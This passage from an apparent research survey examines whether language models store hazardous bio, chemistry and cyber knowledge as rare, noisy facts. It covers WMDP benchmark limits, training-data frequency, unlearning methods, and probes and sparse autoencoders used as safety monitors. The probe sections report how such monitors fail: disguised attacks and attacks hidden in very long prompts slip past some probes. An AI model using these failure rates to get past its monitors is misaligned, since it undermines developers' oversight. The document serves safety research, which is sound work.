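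That can't be the whole explanation. When Merullo and colleagues also deleted weak singular components from OLMo-2, recitation fell to 3.0% on memorised passages and 17.5% on quotations, almost the same levels as after the K-FAC edit. Weak components can evidently hold memorised text as well as noise.

How the researchers chose their edits probably matters as much. Sharma and colleagues searched for the matrix and the amount of deletion that most improved accuracy on each task, then tested that choice on separate questions. Merullo and colleagues instead searched for edits that suppressed recitation. Deletion made GPT-J worse when Sharma and colleagues applied it to early feed-forward layers, so a model could well have one matrix where deletion uncovers rare facts and others where it destroys them.

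*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) offers a more specific account of what LASER removes. Feed-forward layers learn which words usually follow others, so a word like "in" may trigger a generic continuation even when the context calls for a particular name. Trimming these layers weakens that association, so the model can give the right answer. The noise that masks a rare fact would then be a very common pattern rather than a mix of other rare facts.

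LASER's benefit may also be limited to models that recall facts poorly. On the same facts, it raised the accuracy of Llama 2, a stronger model, only from 35.6% to 37.6%. Both results could hold if some rare facts are masked and others depend on the deleted weights, but this is a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by applying both edits to OLMo-2, since they could count how often each fact appears in its training data and see which facts each edit reveals or destroys.

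### Little direct evidence on hazardous facts

No published study appears to have measured loss curvature for hazardous facts. A fairly simple test would be to apply the Goodfire edit and compare the damage to hazardous knowledge with the damage to harmless facts of the same frequency. The nearest results from Merullo and colleagues are for ordinary exam questions, where scores fell from 16.3% to 12.0% in chemistry and from 47.8% to 45.3% in biology. Chemistry questions often require calculation, so the larger drop may reflect the damage to arithmetic.

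Two unlearning studies come closer to answering this question by examining the activations that hazardous text produces. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, ran paraphrased facts from the biology part of the WMDP benchmark through Llama-3.1-8B and identified the directions in which the activations varied most. In the layer they examined, the top 50 directions also accounted for 36.4% of the variance on harmless text from the same field. These directions corresponded to common English words and broad biological terms, while lower-variance directions responded to more specialised content. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, also found that a few directions held most of the variance on the texts they wanted a model to forget, with the rest spread across many minor directions.

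This suggests that hazardous text shares its most prominent directions with harmless text, and that its specialised content is in the tail. But one measurement by Sondej and colleagues suggests the opposite. Hazardous text had about four times as much variance as harmless text along the top directions, and only 1.3 to 1.4 times as much along the bottom ones. By that ratio, the top directions are more specific to hazardous text. Some of this difference is expected, because they selected the top directions for their high variance on hazardous text. Activation variance is also only one of the two ingredients of K-FAC, and a direction can vary little and still affect the loss a great deal.

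McKinney and colleagues used loss curvature to suppress hazardous answers, not to locate the knowledge behind them. They measured the curvature *G* mainly on ordinary Wikipedia text and changed the weights in proportion to *G*⁻¹∇*L*, where ∇*L* is the direction that most quickly makes hazardous text less likely. Multiplying by *G*⁻¹ enlarges the change along flat directions and shrinks it along sharp ones. The accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.3% to 30.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. Changes that barely affect ordinary text are evidently enough to stop a model from giving hazardous answers. But the method makes larger changes along flat directions whatever the target, so its success doesn't show that the hazardous knowledge was stored in those directions.

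## Is hazardous knowledge really rare in training?

Step 2 of the argument is that hazardous knowledge contributes little to the loss. This depends on whether "knowledge" means a single fact or the ability to do something dangerous.

### Common parts and rare parts

Broadly, a dangerous capability in biology combines three things. The first is scientific background, such as how viruses replicate or how laboratories keep cells alive, which textbooks and research papers explain repeatedly. The second is reasoning and planning, which includes putting steps in order, noticing that a result looks wrong and working out why. A model learns this from almost every kind of text, from court judgments to computer code. The third is the specific measurements, conditions and workarounds that only a few documents record.

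Only the details are plausibly rare, so step 2 can be true of a hazardous fact and false of the capability that uses it.

How much protection noisy storage gives depends on how many details a task needs and whether there is another way to get them. Suppose a task needs 20 arbitrary details and a model recalls each correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all 20 right in only 12% of attempts. At 50% per detail, the figure is about one in a million. Noisy storage could therefore make a model fail at a task even if it does everything else well. But a user who can look up a doubtful detail, or test one step at a time, doesn't need the model to get everything right at once. A model with strong background knowledge can also work out some details from principles.

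### What WMDP measures

Researchers often measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* sorts knowledge into green (general science that a model should keep), yellow (specialist knowledge in between) and red (directly dangerous). All the benchmark's questions test yellow knowledge, which they draw from the precursors, neighbours and components of red knowledge.

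An early version had 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Nearly a third of the chemistry questions tested general knowledge. About half of the cybersecurity questions required interpreting low-level machine instructions, program functions or network traffic, which takes skill more than recall.

| Part of a capability | How common in training text | How far WMDP tests it |
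|---|---|---|
| Background | Very common, though less so for specialist topics | Much of the biology and chemistry |
| Reasoning and planning | Present in nearly every kind of text | Code-reading questions, but no long plans |
| Specific details | Often in only a few documents | Some, without the most sensitive |

WMDP is therefore weakest on the details, where step 2 is most plausible. A high score also doesn't establish a dangerous capability. *The WMDP Benchmark* notes that a high-scoring model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the same point about its own chemistry results.

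Open models now do well on the benchmark, with four of them scoring between 78% and 86% on biology and between 65% and 77% on chemistry in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Such scores would be surprising if the material were rare enough for models to store it badly, but they overstate what the models know. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed three models the answer options without the questions, and all three still picked the right answer for 32% of the biology items. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) removed the options instead, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, fell from 79% to 43%. Many of its correct choices evidently came from guessing or from knowledge too partial to produce an answer without the options.

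OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the four open models, scored 86.3% on WMDP's biology questions. Yet OpenAI had filtered the model's training text for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The filter may have covered less than WMDP does, or the model may infer many answers from ordinary biology. Either way, the score suggests that WMDP mostly tests background knowledge.

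The WMDP Benchmark also reports results on 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Two open models, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, did about as well on these as on the public questions. If the sensitive material were much rarer and rarity led to worse storage, the models should have scored lower on the unpublished questions. This is only weak evidence against step 2, because sensitive questions aren't necessarily obscure and multiple-choice questions reward partial knowledge.

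### How much text a filter flags

Developers who filter hazardous text out of training data have to decide what counts as hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues built a list of 6,178 terms from the papers behind WMDP's biology questions and flagged any document that contained at least two. This flagged 8.42% of 410 million web documents. Many of these had nothing to do with weapons, because the list included terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". A language model labeled only 11% of about 75,000 flagged web documents as relevant, which would bring the share down to about 1%. A classifier trained partly on those labels flagged 0.94%.

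Even that 1% is the share of text about WMDP's yellow topics, not about weapons. The WMDP team collected 24,453 biology papers, roughly 150 million tokens, as examples of text for a model to forget. As a narrower estimate, one copy of each would make up 0.001% of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, although the collection is only a sample of the relevant literature. Lee and colleagues scored the collection's sentences for hazard, using keywords and a threshold they chose, and marked only 40.5% of it as hazardous.

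None of these shares measures how often any one fact appears. If three of the 410 million web documents mention a particular detail, the term list still flags about 35 million documents, more than ten million times as many. A filter can flag a large share of the text because the topic is broad, even if each fact within that topic is extremely rare.

Counting words has the same problem. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) searched 8.6 trillion tokens of the training data of Apertus, an open Swiss model family, for 17 terms from a book on chemical weapons. About 3 million English documents contained at least one. But the counts were highest for familiar substances such as glycerine and nitric acid, which people mostly discuss for other reasons. Rarer terms clearly linked to weapons also appeared in substantial numbers in other languages, where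 an English filter would miss them.

The share of documents flagged as hazardous can also miss relevant text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. They cite GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some French from snippets quoted in English pages. Their experiments removed medical knowledge, not hazardous knowledge, but a dangerous detail could likewise appear in one sentence of a long, otherwise harmless review article.

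### From frequency to loss contribution

Even an exact count wouldn't settle step 2, because loss contribution also depends on how much a fact helps each time it comes up. Suppose a model could store two facts, A and B, and each takes 10 bits because it consists of ten independent yes-or-no details. One text in a million mentions A but brings up only one of its details, so knowing A saves 1 bit of loss. One text in ten million mentions B but goes through all ten details, so knowing B saves 10 bits. The average savings per text are

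A: 1/1,000,000 × 1 bit = 0.000001 bits

B: 1/10,000,000 × 10 bits = 0.000001 bits

Since A and B take up the same amount of space, an ideal network would give them equal capacity, even though B is ten times rarer. A specialist subject could be like B if few documents mention it but those that do discuss it at length.

This effect is limited because knowing a fact can't lower a language model's loss on one text by more bits than the fact contains, and B has already reached that maximum. A detail that appears in three documents will therefore stay below the frequency threshold that Gu and colleagues found, unless something in training makes it count for more.

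Developers have several ways of doing that, usually without aiming at any particular fact:

- They repeat good documents. Part of the Apertus data contained up to eight copies of some high-quality pages. Eight copies of every text about B would multiply its loss contribution by eight.
- They favour science late in training. O'Brien and colleagues trained mainly on general web pages, but academic text made up 30% of their final phase.
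- They can have a language model rewrite a paper as, for example, a lecture, an article and an exam. If all four versions go into training, the same fact comes up four times as often, in wording that varies.
- They train further on particular fields. *RedSage* (2026) describes a security model whose developers found that cybersecurity text made up about 0.5% of FineWeb, a large web dataset. They then made such text most of the mixture for a further round of training.

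All of these give published science a larger share of the training loss than its share of the web. They have much less effect on a detail recorded only in an old forum post. Filtering has the opposite effect, and several developers say they filter out weapons-related text. O'Brien and colleagues note that none of these developers discloses how much it removes, so outsiders can't calculate the net effect for a commercial model.

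### Biology and cybersecurity

Step 2 is more plausible for biology than for cybersecurity. Much offensive security work consists of understanding code and finding mistakes in it. Developers train models to do this because programmers fix bugs the same way. Code alone made up 2.7% of the Apertus text that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed, about five times the share of security text in FineWeb. A model that is excellent at programming has already learned much of what an attacker needs, even if its training data contained few descriptions of attacks.

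Missing details also matter less in cybersecurity than in biology. An attacker's model can run a program and, if it fails, try again within seconds, so it can discover facts about a target that no training document contains. In biology, each test may take days of skilled work with physical materials. Some of that skill is hard to put in writing, so it may be rare in text even if it is common in laboratories.

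In older WMDP results, Yi-34B, an open model tested in 2024, scored 76% on biology and only 46% on cybersecurity. A likelier explanation than cybersecurity being rarer in training data is that the biology questions test recall of published science, while many of the security questions require careful reasoning about code, at which models were then much weaker.

By mid-2026, developers considered their models a concern in both fields. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises the companies' own assessments. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but did not conclude that it had crossed the threshold for helping experts create novel ones. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity, and added protections around AI agents' search for software vulnerabilities.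 Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Such ratings don't show whether a model's strength comes from stored details or from background knowledge and reasoning. Marshall and colleagues also describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work related to virology. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no statistically significant difference overall, though there were signs that it helped with some steps. So many people in both groups failed to complete the work that the trial could have missed a real effect. Still, a model can score well on biology questions without its knowledge being enough to get a beginner through an experiment.

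### A separable tail or inherently dual-use?

Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, treat the most dangerous biological knowledge as a small part that can be separated from the rest. They divide biology into three tiers: a "minute proportion" that could contribute to a catastrophe, a broader set of dual-use research for vetted scientists, and everything else, which models should answer freely. Experts wrote 542 prompts to mark the boundaries between tiers. But "minute" is the experts' judgment, not a measured share of any training set, and Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that risk currently follows a gradient, without a sharp threshold.

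Training experiments offer this side some support. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that Anthropic could remove weapons-related text and preserve useful abilities. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes how to confine biology knowledge from Wikipedia to chosen parameters during training, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes how to give each of four dual-use fields its own module. But the last two methods separate whole fields. A module trained on virology papers contains vaccine research along with anything dangerous, so isolating it doesn't show that the dangerous part can be separated from the rest of virology. The experimenters chose to make the four fields 1% of the training mixture, so that figure isn't evidence of how common those fields normally are.

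Lee and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that hazardous and harmless knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. In their plot of Qwen2.5-14B's internal activations, 43% of ordinary virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of WMDP's biology questions. This overlap doesn't settle the question, because the plot kept only two of 5,120 dimensions and the questions might be easy to separate in the others. WMDP also excludes the red knowledge that ought to differ most from ordinary virology.

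Ronchetti (2026) extends the argument to cybersecurity and chemistry in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*. He contends that a model represents defensive and offensive tasks similarly in its early and middle layers, and that the representations diverge mainly in deeper layers. This is most convincing for security, where checking that a patch works and exploiting the flaw it fixes may require the same understanding of the code. *The WMDP Benchmark* likewise describes security knowledge as often dual-use and warns that removing it could hurt defenders as much as attackers.

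The two sides disagree less than it seems, because one is mostly describing specific details and the other background and skill. A dangerous detail can be rare and separable even if the expertise needed to use it is neither. On present evidence, step 2 is plausible for arbitrary details in biology and chemistry, doubtful for the capabilities built on them, and weakest for cybersecurity. A more direct test would be to count how often each item on a vetted list of sensitive details appears in a searchable training set such as the Apertus one. The researchers would have to keep the list secret, so their result would be hard for others to check.

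## Can probes and sparse autoencoders find hazardous knowledge?

Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are better suited to *topic detection*, which means noticing that a conversation is about something dangerous, than to finding out whether a model holds dangerous facts that nobody has yet asked it for. Both methods read activations, which exist only while the network is processing a text, so they can't detect a fact that is stored in the weights but not called up by the text.

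A model can recognise a dangerous topic without knowing the dangerous details. If a developer removed every weapons-related detail from the training data, the model could probably still recognise a question about weapons from its vocabulary. A probe would then flag the question even though the model had no useful answer. A probe can also miss knowledge that is present, since a model that knows a dangerous procedure may show no trace of it while translating a menu. Most published successes are in topic detection, so they provide little evidence about whether models store rare, dangerous details noisily.

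### A rare signal among a million texts

A rare topic is hard to detect even if the signal is fairly clear. Suppose a readout averages 1 on texts about some topic and 0 on all other texts, with bell-shaped noise around both values. One text in 10,000 is about the topic, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever the readout is above 0.5.

For the noise, take the rough estimate from toy networks, which gave a standard deviation of 0.37 for a feature a hundred times rarer than average. The same reasoning gives 0.26 for a feature 25 times rarer than average. A million texts would then include 100 about the topic, with these results:

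| Readout | Original noise | Topic texts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.26 | 97 | 27,000 |
| Single | 0.37 | 91 | 88,000 |
| Average of 16, independent noise | 0.26 | 100 | 0 |
| Average of 16, independent noise | 0.37 | 100 | 0.03 |
| Average of 16, correlated noise | 0.26 | 100 | 520 |
| Average of 16, correlated noise | 0.37 | 99 | 10,600 |

A single readout catches nearly every text about the topic, but it raises at least 280 false alarms for each correct one. The basic problem is that harmless texts are so numerous, and extra noise makes it worse. Noise matters more when the monitor is stricter. With the threshold raised to 1, the monitor misses half of the topic texts. It raises 60 false alarms for 50 correct ones at the lower noise level, and 3,400 for the same 50 at the higher level.

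Averaging 16 readouts divides the standard deviation of the noise by four, which almost eliminates errors. But that works only if the noise in each readout is independent of the noise in the others. If every pair of readouts has a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average of *n* readouts is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

The last two rows of the table use a correlation of 0.3. Adding more readouts would help only a little, because the variance cannot fall below ρσ². At the higher noise level, even an unlimited number of readouts would leave 6,800 false alarms.

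In real networks, the noise is correlated across readouts because much of it comes from other features in the same text. An article about storing vaccines keeps related features active from one sentence to the next, so readouts at different words pick up much of the same interference. Readouts from different layers share it too, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. False alarms will therefore cluster on harmless texts about subjects close to the hazardous one.

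### Probes in deployed systems

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect cyberattack requests from Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations as it processes a user's prompt. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. It missed 8.6% of short attack requests, and 42% of those that another model had disguised. If one request in 10,000 were a short, undisguised attack and the rest were ordinary coding prompts, the probe would raise about 77 false alarms for every attack it caught.

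Two ways of combining a probe's readouts fail differently on very long prompts. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in them, because the few relevant words hardly moved the average. Another probe, which used the highest scores anywhere in the prompt, missed none of these attacks but flagged 82% of harmless prompts of similar length. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so noise had many chances to produce a high score. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a 900,000-token prompt would cause at least one 59% of the time.

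The selected probe averages over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues also pass doubtful cases to a language model, which reads the text itself. When the probe passed on about 8% of cases, the two together made fewer errors than either alone, though the margin of uncertainty was wide. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

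Anthropic tested a similar arrangement for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on all of a model's layers and averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word couldn't trigger an alarm. They ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a month of real traffic. The probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges, or fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe picked out.

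The second classifier is useful partly because its mistakes differ from the probe's. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores were less correlated with those of a separate language-model classifier than the scores of two language-model classifiers were with each other. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks, as the formula for correlated noise would predict. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

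Both systems detect hazardous topics that are common in training text, so neither tests how networks store rare facts. Training Anthropic's probe on more than about a quarter of the available labeled examples brought no improvement.

### From topics to facts

Some probes respond more to alarming language than to danger. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and the same question about a person. On these prompts, the probes clearly outperformed a classifier that saw only the text. But on a separate set, they flagged between 29% and 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. In earlier work that Tsatsos summarises, classifiers that counted words matched probes at detecting malicious requests, and both did badly on new kinds of text.

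His main result is more encouraging for monitoring. The direction that separated unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees with further training, yet a probe trained on the original model worked about as well on the retrained versions. Topic detection apparently works with a fairly inexact direction, but finding out which facts a model holds demands more of a probe.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, show how much harder probing becomes when the wording doesn't reveal the label. On some public safety datasets, a probe was nearly perfect after 32 labelled examples, so they built six harder datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, a user asks how to print passable twenty-pound notes in the first text and passable stage money in the second.

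Their dataset of true and false statements comes closest to testing what a model knows. It includes the statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, paired with a false version that says Marine Corps. A probe can't reliably tell these apart unless the model holds some information about Darnell, or can infer the answer. The error is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement and a randomly chosen false one the wrong way round, so guessing gives 0.5. For the Qwen2.5 family, a model with *N* billion parameters and a probe trained on *D* labels had an error of roughly

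*E* = *E*₀ + (0.5 − *E*₀) × 3,400/(3,400 + *D*√*N*), where *E*₀ = 0.15*N*^(−0.22)

*E*₀ is the lowest error that any number of labels can achieve, and it falls by about 14% each time the model doubles in size. The formula gives these values:

| Labels | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

With 32 labels, a probe is close to guessing even on facts that a better-trained probe can pick out. The formula's predictions typically differ from the measured errors by 0.03. Probes on Qwen3.5 models needed about an eighth as many labels as probes on Qwen2.5 models of the same size, and a simpler probe that reads only the last token also needed fewer.

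These are non-hazardous facts from Wikidata, and the overall error combines well-known subjects with obscure ones, so it can't show whether rare facts are harder to read. Researchers could test this by sorting the test statements according to how often each fact appears in a model's training data. If step 3 of the argument is right, the error should stay higher on rare facts than on common ones, even with a million labels.

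A similar test for hazardous knowledge would be difficult. Training the probe directly would require thousands of true and false statements about dangerous details. Few people could label them, and the dataset would itself be dangerous. An evaluator might instead train the probe on harmless facts and apply it to a short, secret list of dangerous ones. But Wu and Wei's formula doesn't cover that kind of transfer, so a poor score could mean that the probe failed to transfer to the new subject.

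### Why SAEs miss rare features

An SAE needs no labels, but if a feature is rare, the model may store it poorly, and the SAE may then leave out whatever the model did store.

The second loss arises because SAE training minimises the average squared reconstruction error, plus a penalty for using many features at once. If a feature appears on a fraction *p* of tokens with strength *a*, leaving it out adds roughly *pa*² to the average error. An SAE with a fixed number of dictionary entries will therefore tend to learn the features with the largest *pa*². Poor storage adds to the problem, because a feature at half the strength has to be four times as common to reduce the error by the same amount. However, rarer features in toy networks had slightly longer direction vectors, which would offset this a little.

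Muhamed and colleagues started from a 2024 experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The experiment used three SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, though only about 12 million in the largest became active. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance that an SAE had a feature for a concept depended closely on how often the concept's name appeared in text. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of active features. By that rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires an SAE with around a billion active features.

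That soon becomes impractical. Each feature in an SAE needs two lists of numbers, one for detecting it and one for reconstructing it, both as long as the layer is wide. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, a billion features would take about 8 trillion weights, a thousand times as many as the model itself has. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, a model with 410 million parameters could learn an invented biography that appeared once in about 400 million tokens. Under the rule, an SAE would need about as many features as the model has parameters to give that person a feature of their own.

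In the same experiment, an SAE missed knowledge that the model had. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The frequency relation alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from the model and how much from the SAE, because the two were trained on very similar text.

A sparse autoencoder can capture a concept without having a dedicated feature for it, because several broader features can identify the concept together. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" identify New York City. A dangerous procedure could likewise appear as a combination of common laboratory features, none of which would look suspicious on its own.

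A more recent theory supports the link with frequency. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is a sum of a few basic features from a fixed set. Under some further conditions, increasingly large SAEs recover these features in order from most to least common in their own training text. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two models that turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs also appeared in all five larger sizes. This suggests that larger SAEs mostly add rarer features to the common ones, though the sizes tested are far too small to include very rare facts.

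### Training an SAE on a specialist subject

If frequency in the SAE's training text is what matters, researchers can change that text instead of building a bigger dictionary. Muhamed and colleagues did this to develop specialised SAEs. They used a small sample of text on the chosen subject to retrieve similar passages from a large general collection, then fine-tuned an existing general SAE on those passages. In their physics experiment, 9,200 tokens of sample text led to 13.9 million tokens of retrieved text. The best simple retrieval method compared meanings instead of matching words, and it also worked better on an unfamiliar kind of physics text.

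Even within a specialist subject some concepts are much rarer than others, so they also tried replacing the average loss with a *tilted* loss,

(1/*t*) ln[(1/*N*) Σ exp(*tL*ᵢ)]

where *L*ᵢ is the loss on text *i* and *N* is the number of texts. When *t* is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and when *t* is large, it is close to the worst loss in the batch. Suppose 99 texts each have a loss of 1 and one unusual text has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 1.04, and improving the unusual text from 5 to 4 lowers it by only 0.01. With *t* = 10, the tilted loss is 4.54, and the same improvement lowers it by 1. Training then concentrates on the text that the dictionary represents worst.

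Specialised SAEs covered more of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE given the same extra training on general text, and training with a tilted loss increased the coverage. In a small model trained on children's stories, the tilted loss slightly raised the average error but reduced the error on rare words.

Muhamed and colleagues tested the practical benefit of a specialised SAE on short biographies. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then used SAE features to find and remove the gender information. For the group on which the classifier did worst, accuracy was 76.0% with a general SAE and 88.5% with the specialised one. The specialised SAE had 908 active features on the biographies, and the general one had 602. But when they retrained the classifier after removing the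 gender features, the gap almost disappeared, with accuracies of 89.0% and 89.5%.

These experiments covered physics, toxic language and biographies, not hazardous knowledge. Others have since applied the approach to biosecurity. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) lists SAEs fine-tuned on biology text for Google's Gemma models, including one trained on the WMDP collection of papers. A specialised SAE could find features that a general one would miss. But it can only learn features that its training text activates, so someone still has to supply passages that bring out the dangerous detail. If the model never stored that detail, training the SAE on the right passages can't recover it.

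### Do SAEs find more than probes?

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two tools on prompts about biological weapons. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, they trained one classifier on SAE features and another on raw activations. The SAEs had been trained on extra biology text, which improved their results on most test sets. On harmful and harmless prompts that the team had translated into other languages or encoded, the feature classifier scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The raw-activation classifier did slightly better on prompts written by people. The team asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

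They also trained a classifier only on the *residual*, the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and it did about as well as the classifiers trained on the SAE's features or on raw activations. This suggests that the SAE had left out a good deal. They suggest that the sparsity penalty makes the SAE understate each feature's strength, which would leave a faint copy of every feature in the residual. Whatever the reason, a researcher who examined only the SAE's features would ignore a part of the activation that also carries information about weapons.

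The features were more useful for finding mistakes in the training data. One feature that strongly predicted "harmless" activated on instructions about academic formatting, which happened to be common in the harmless examples. Raw activations contained the same misleading pattern, but it was much harder to spot.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison, with 113 classification tasks on harmless subjects. They tested training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test texts that differed from the training texts. For scarce and unbalanced data, adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods did not improve results on average when the researchers chose the best method on separate validation data. SAEs might be expected to help most when labels are scarce, because a probe can then choose among a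 few meaningful features instead of thousands of raw coordinates. SAE probes also did no better than ordinary probes with wrong labels, and they did worse on most of the altered texts.

Even in their most unbalanced tasks, the smaller class made up 5% of examples, 500 times the share in the earlier illustration. The result is therefore good evidence about learning from few examples, but weaker evidence about monitoring for very rare events.

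Poorly tuned SAEs might explain some of the disappointing results. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built toy activations from 50 known features, about 11 of which were active at a time. When they allowed the SAE to use only five at a time, it learned mixtures of features that tend to occur together. Training favored these mixtures because their reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active features.

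This weakens the case against SAEs in principle, but probably doesn't change the result of the comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues had already noticed that SAEs with more active features made better probes, and they used the least sparse ones available at each dictionary size. Changing the number of active features also doesn't add features for concepts too rare to be in the dictionary. For a hazardous topic that an evaluator can already describe and label, an ordinary probe is the better first choice. An SAE is more useful for discovering something that nobody thought to label, but its bias towards common features also does the most harm there.

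### How to read a negative result

When a topic probe doesn't activate, the conversation probably isn't about the topic, provided the text resembles what the probe was tested on. This result is no evidence about what else the model has learned. If a probe fails to separate true statements about a dangerous procedure from false ones, the model may lack the facts, but a probe with only a few dozen labels would probably fail even if the model had them. A probe may also fail because the model combines the information in a form that a linear readout can't recover, as in Shi and colleagues' example of two features that share one dimension.

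A missing SAE feature is stronger evidence that a model lacks a fact when the SAE has features for more of the facts the model has learned. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has learned a dangerous fact. Suppose also that the SAE never has a feature for a fact the model hasn't learned. If the SAE has features for 60% of learned facts, as it did for the London boroughs, a missing feature lowers that chance to 29%. If it has features for only 1% of learned facts as rare as this one, the chance falls only to 49.7%.

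Evaluators could measure that detection rate with harmless facts. They would choose obscure facts that appear in the training data about as often as the dangerous one, confirm that the model can recall them, and check how many the probe or SAE picks up. If the tool found 95 out of 100, a negative result on the dangerous fact would be fairly convincing. The comparison would be less reliable if the model had later been trained to refuse questions about weapons, because that training could have changed its activations for dangerous subjects but not for harmless trivia.

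## Is rare knowledge easier or harder to unlearn?

A developer can remove knowledge from a model without finding where the model stores it, because unlearning needs only examples of what the model should lose. Noisy storage could make a rare fact easier or harder to unlearn. If the model stores the fact with low fidelity, a small change to the weights should destroy it. But if the fact overlaps heavily with other knowledge, removing it should do more damage to that knowledge.

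### Two ways to make a model forget

*Gradient ascent* is ordinary training in reverse. In training, the gradient of the loss gives the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the weights the opposite way. Gradient ascent calculates the gradient *g* on the forget set and moves the weights θ along it, with a step size η:

θ′ = θ + η*g*

Left to run, this ruins the whole model, so developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set.

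A standard approximation, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, use to analyse unlearning, gives the effect of one step on any other data. If *r* is the gradient of the loss on the retain set, the step raises the retain loss by about η(*g* · *r*). It raises the loss on the forget set itself by about η(*g* · *g*). Dividing one by the other gives the price of forgetting, in retain loss per unit of forget loss:

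price = (*g* · *r*) / (*g* · *g*)

Each unit of forgetting does more damage to retained knowledge when that knowledge overlaps with what is being removed. Fidelity determines how much forgetting is needed. Suppose a model answers a rare question correctly with a probability of 60% and a common one with 99%, and the developer wants both down to 1%. In log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the rare fact has to fall by 5.0 and the common one by 9.2. Removing the rare fact therefore takes only about half as much forgetting, but if it overlaps so much with retained knowledge that each unit does four times as much damage, the total damage is about twice as large.

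Gradient ascent also pushes harder on facts that the model holds weakly. Each step lowers the right answer's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, so the first step pushes the rare fact in this example 40 times as hard as the common one. The push grows as *p* falls, so it is strongest when *p* is close to zero and the fact is already gone.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which the creators of the WMDP benchmark introduced, changes a model's activations instead of lowering the probability of its answers. Going by the description that Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, give, it works like this:

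1. Choose a layer and a random direction in its activation space.
2. Run a text from the forget set through the model, and penalise the distance between its activations at that layer and a target along the random direction.
3. Run a text from the retain set, and penalise any departure from the activations that the original model produced.
4. Adjust the feed-forward weights of that layer and the two before it to reduce both penalties, then repeat with new texts.

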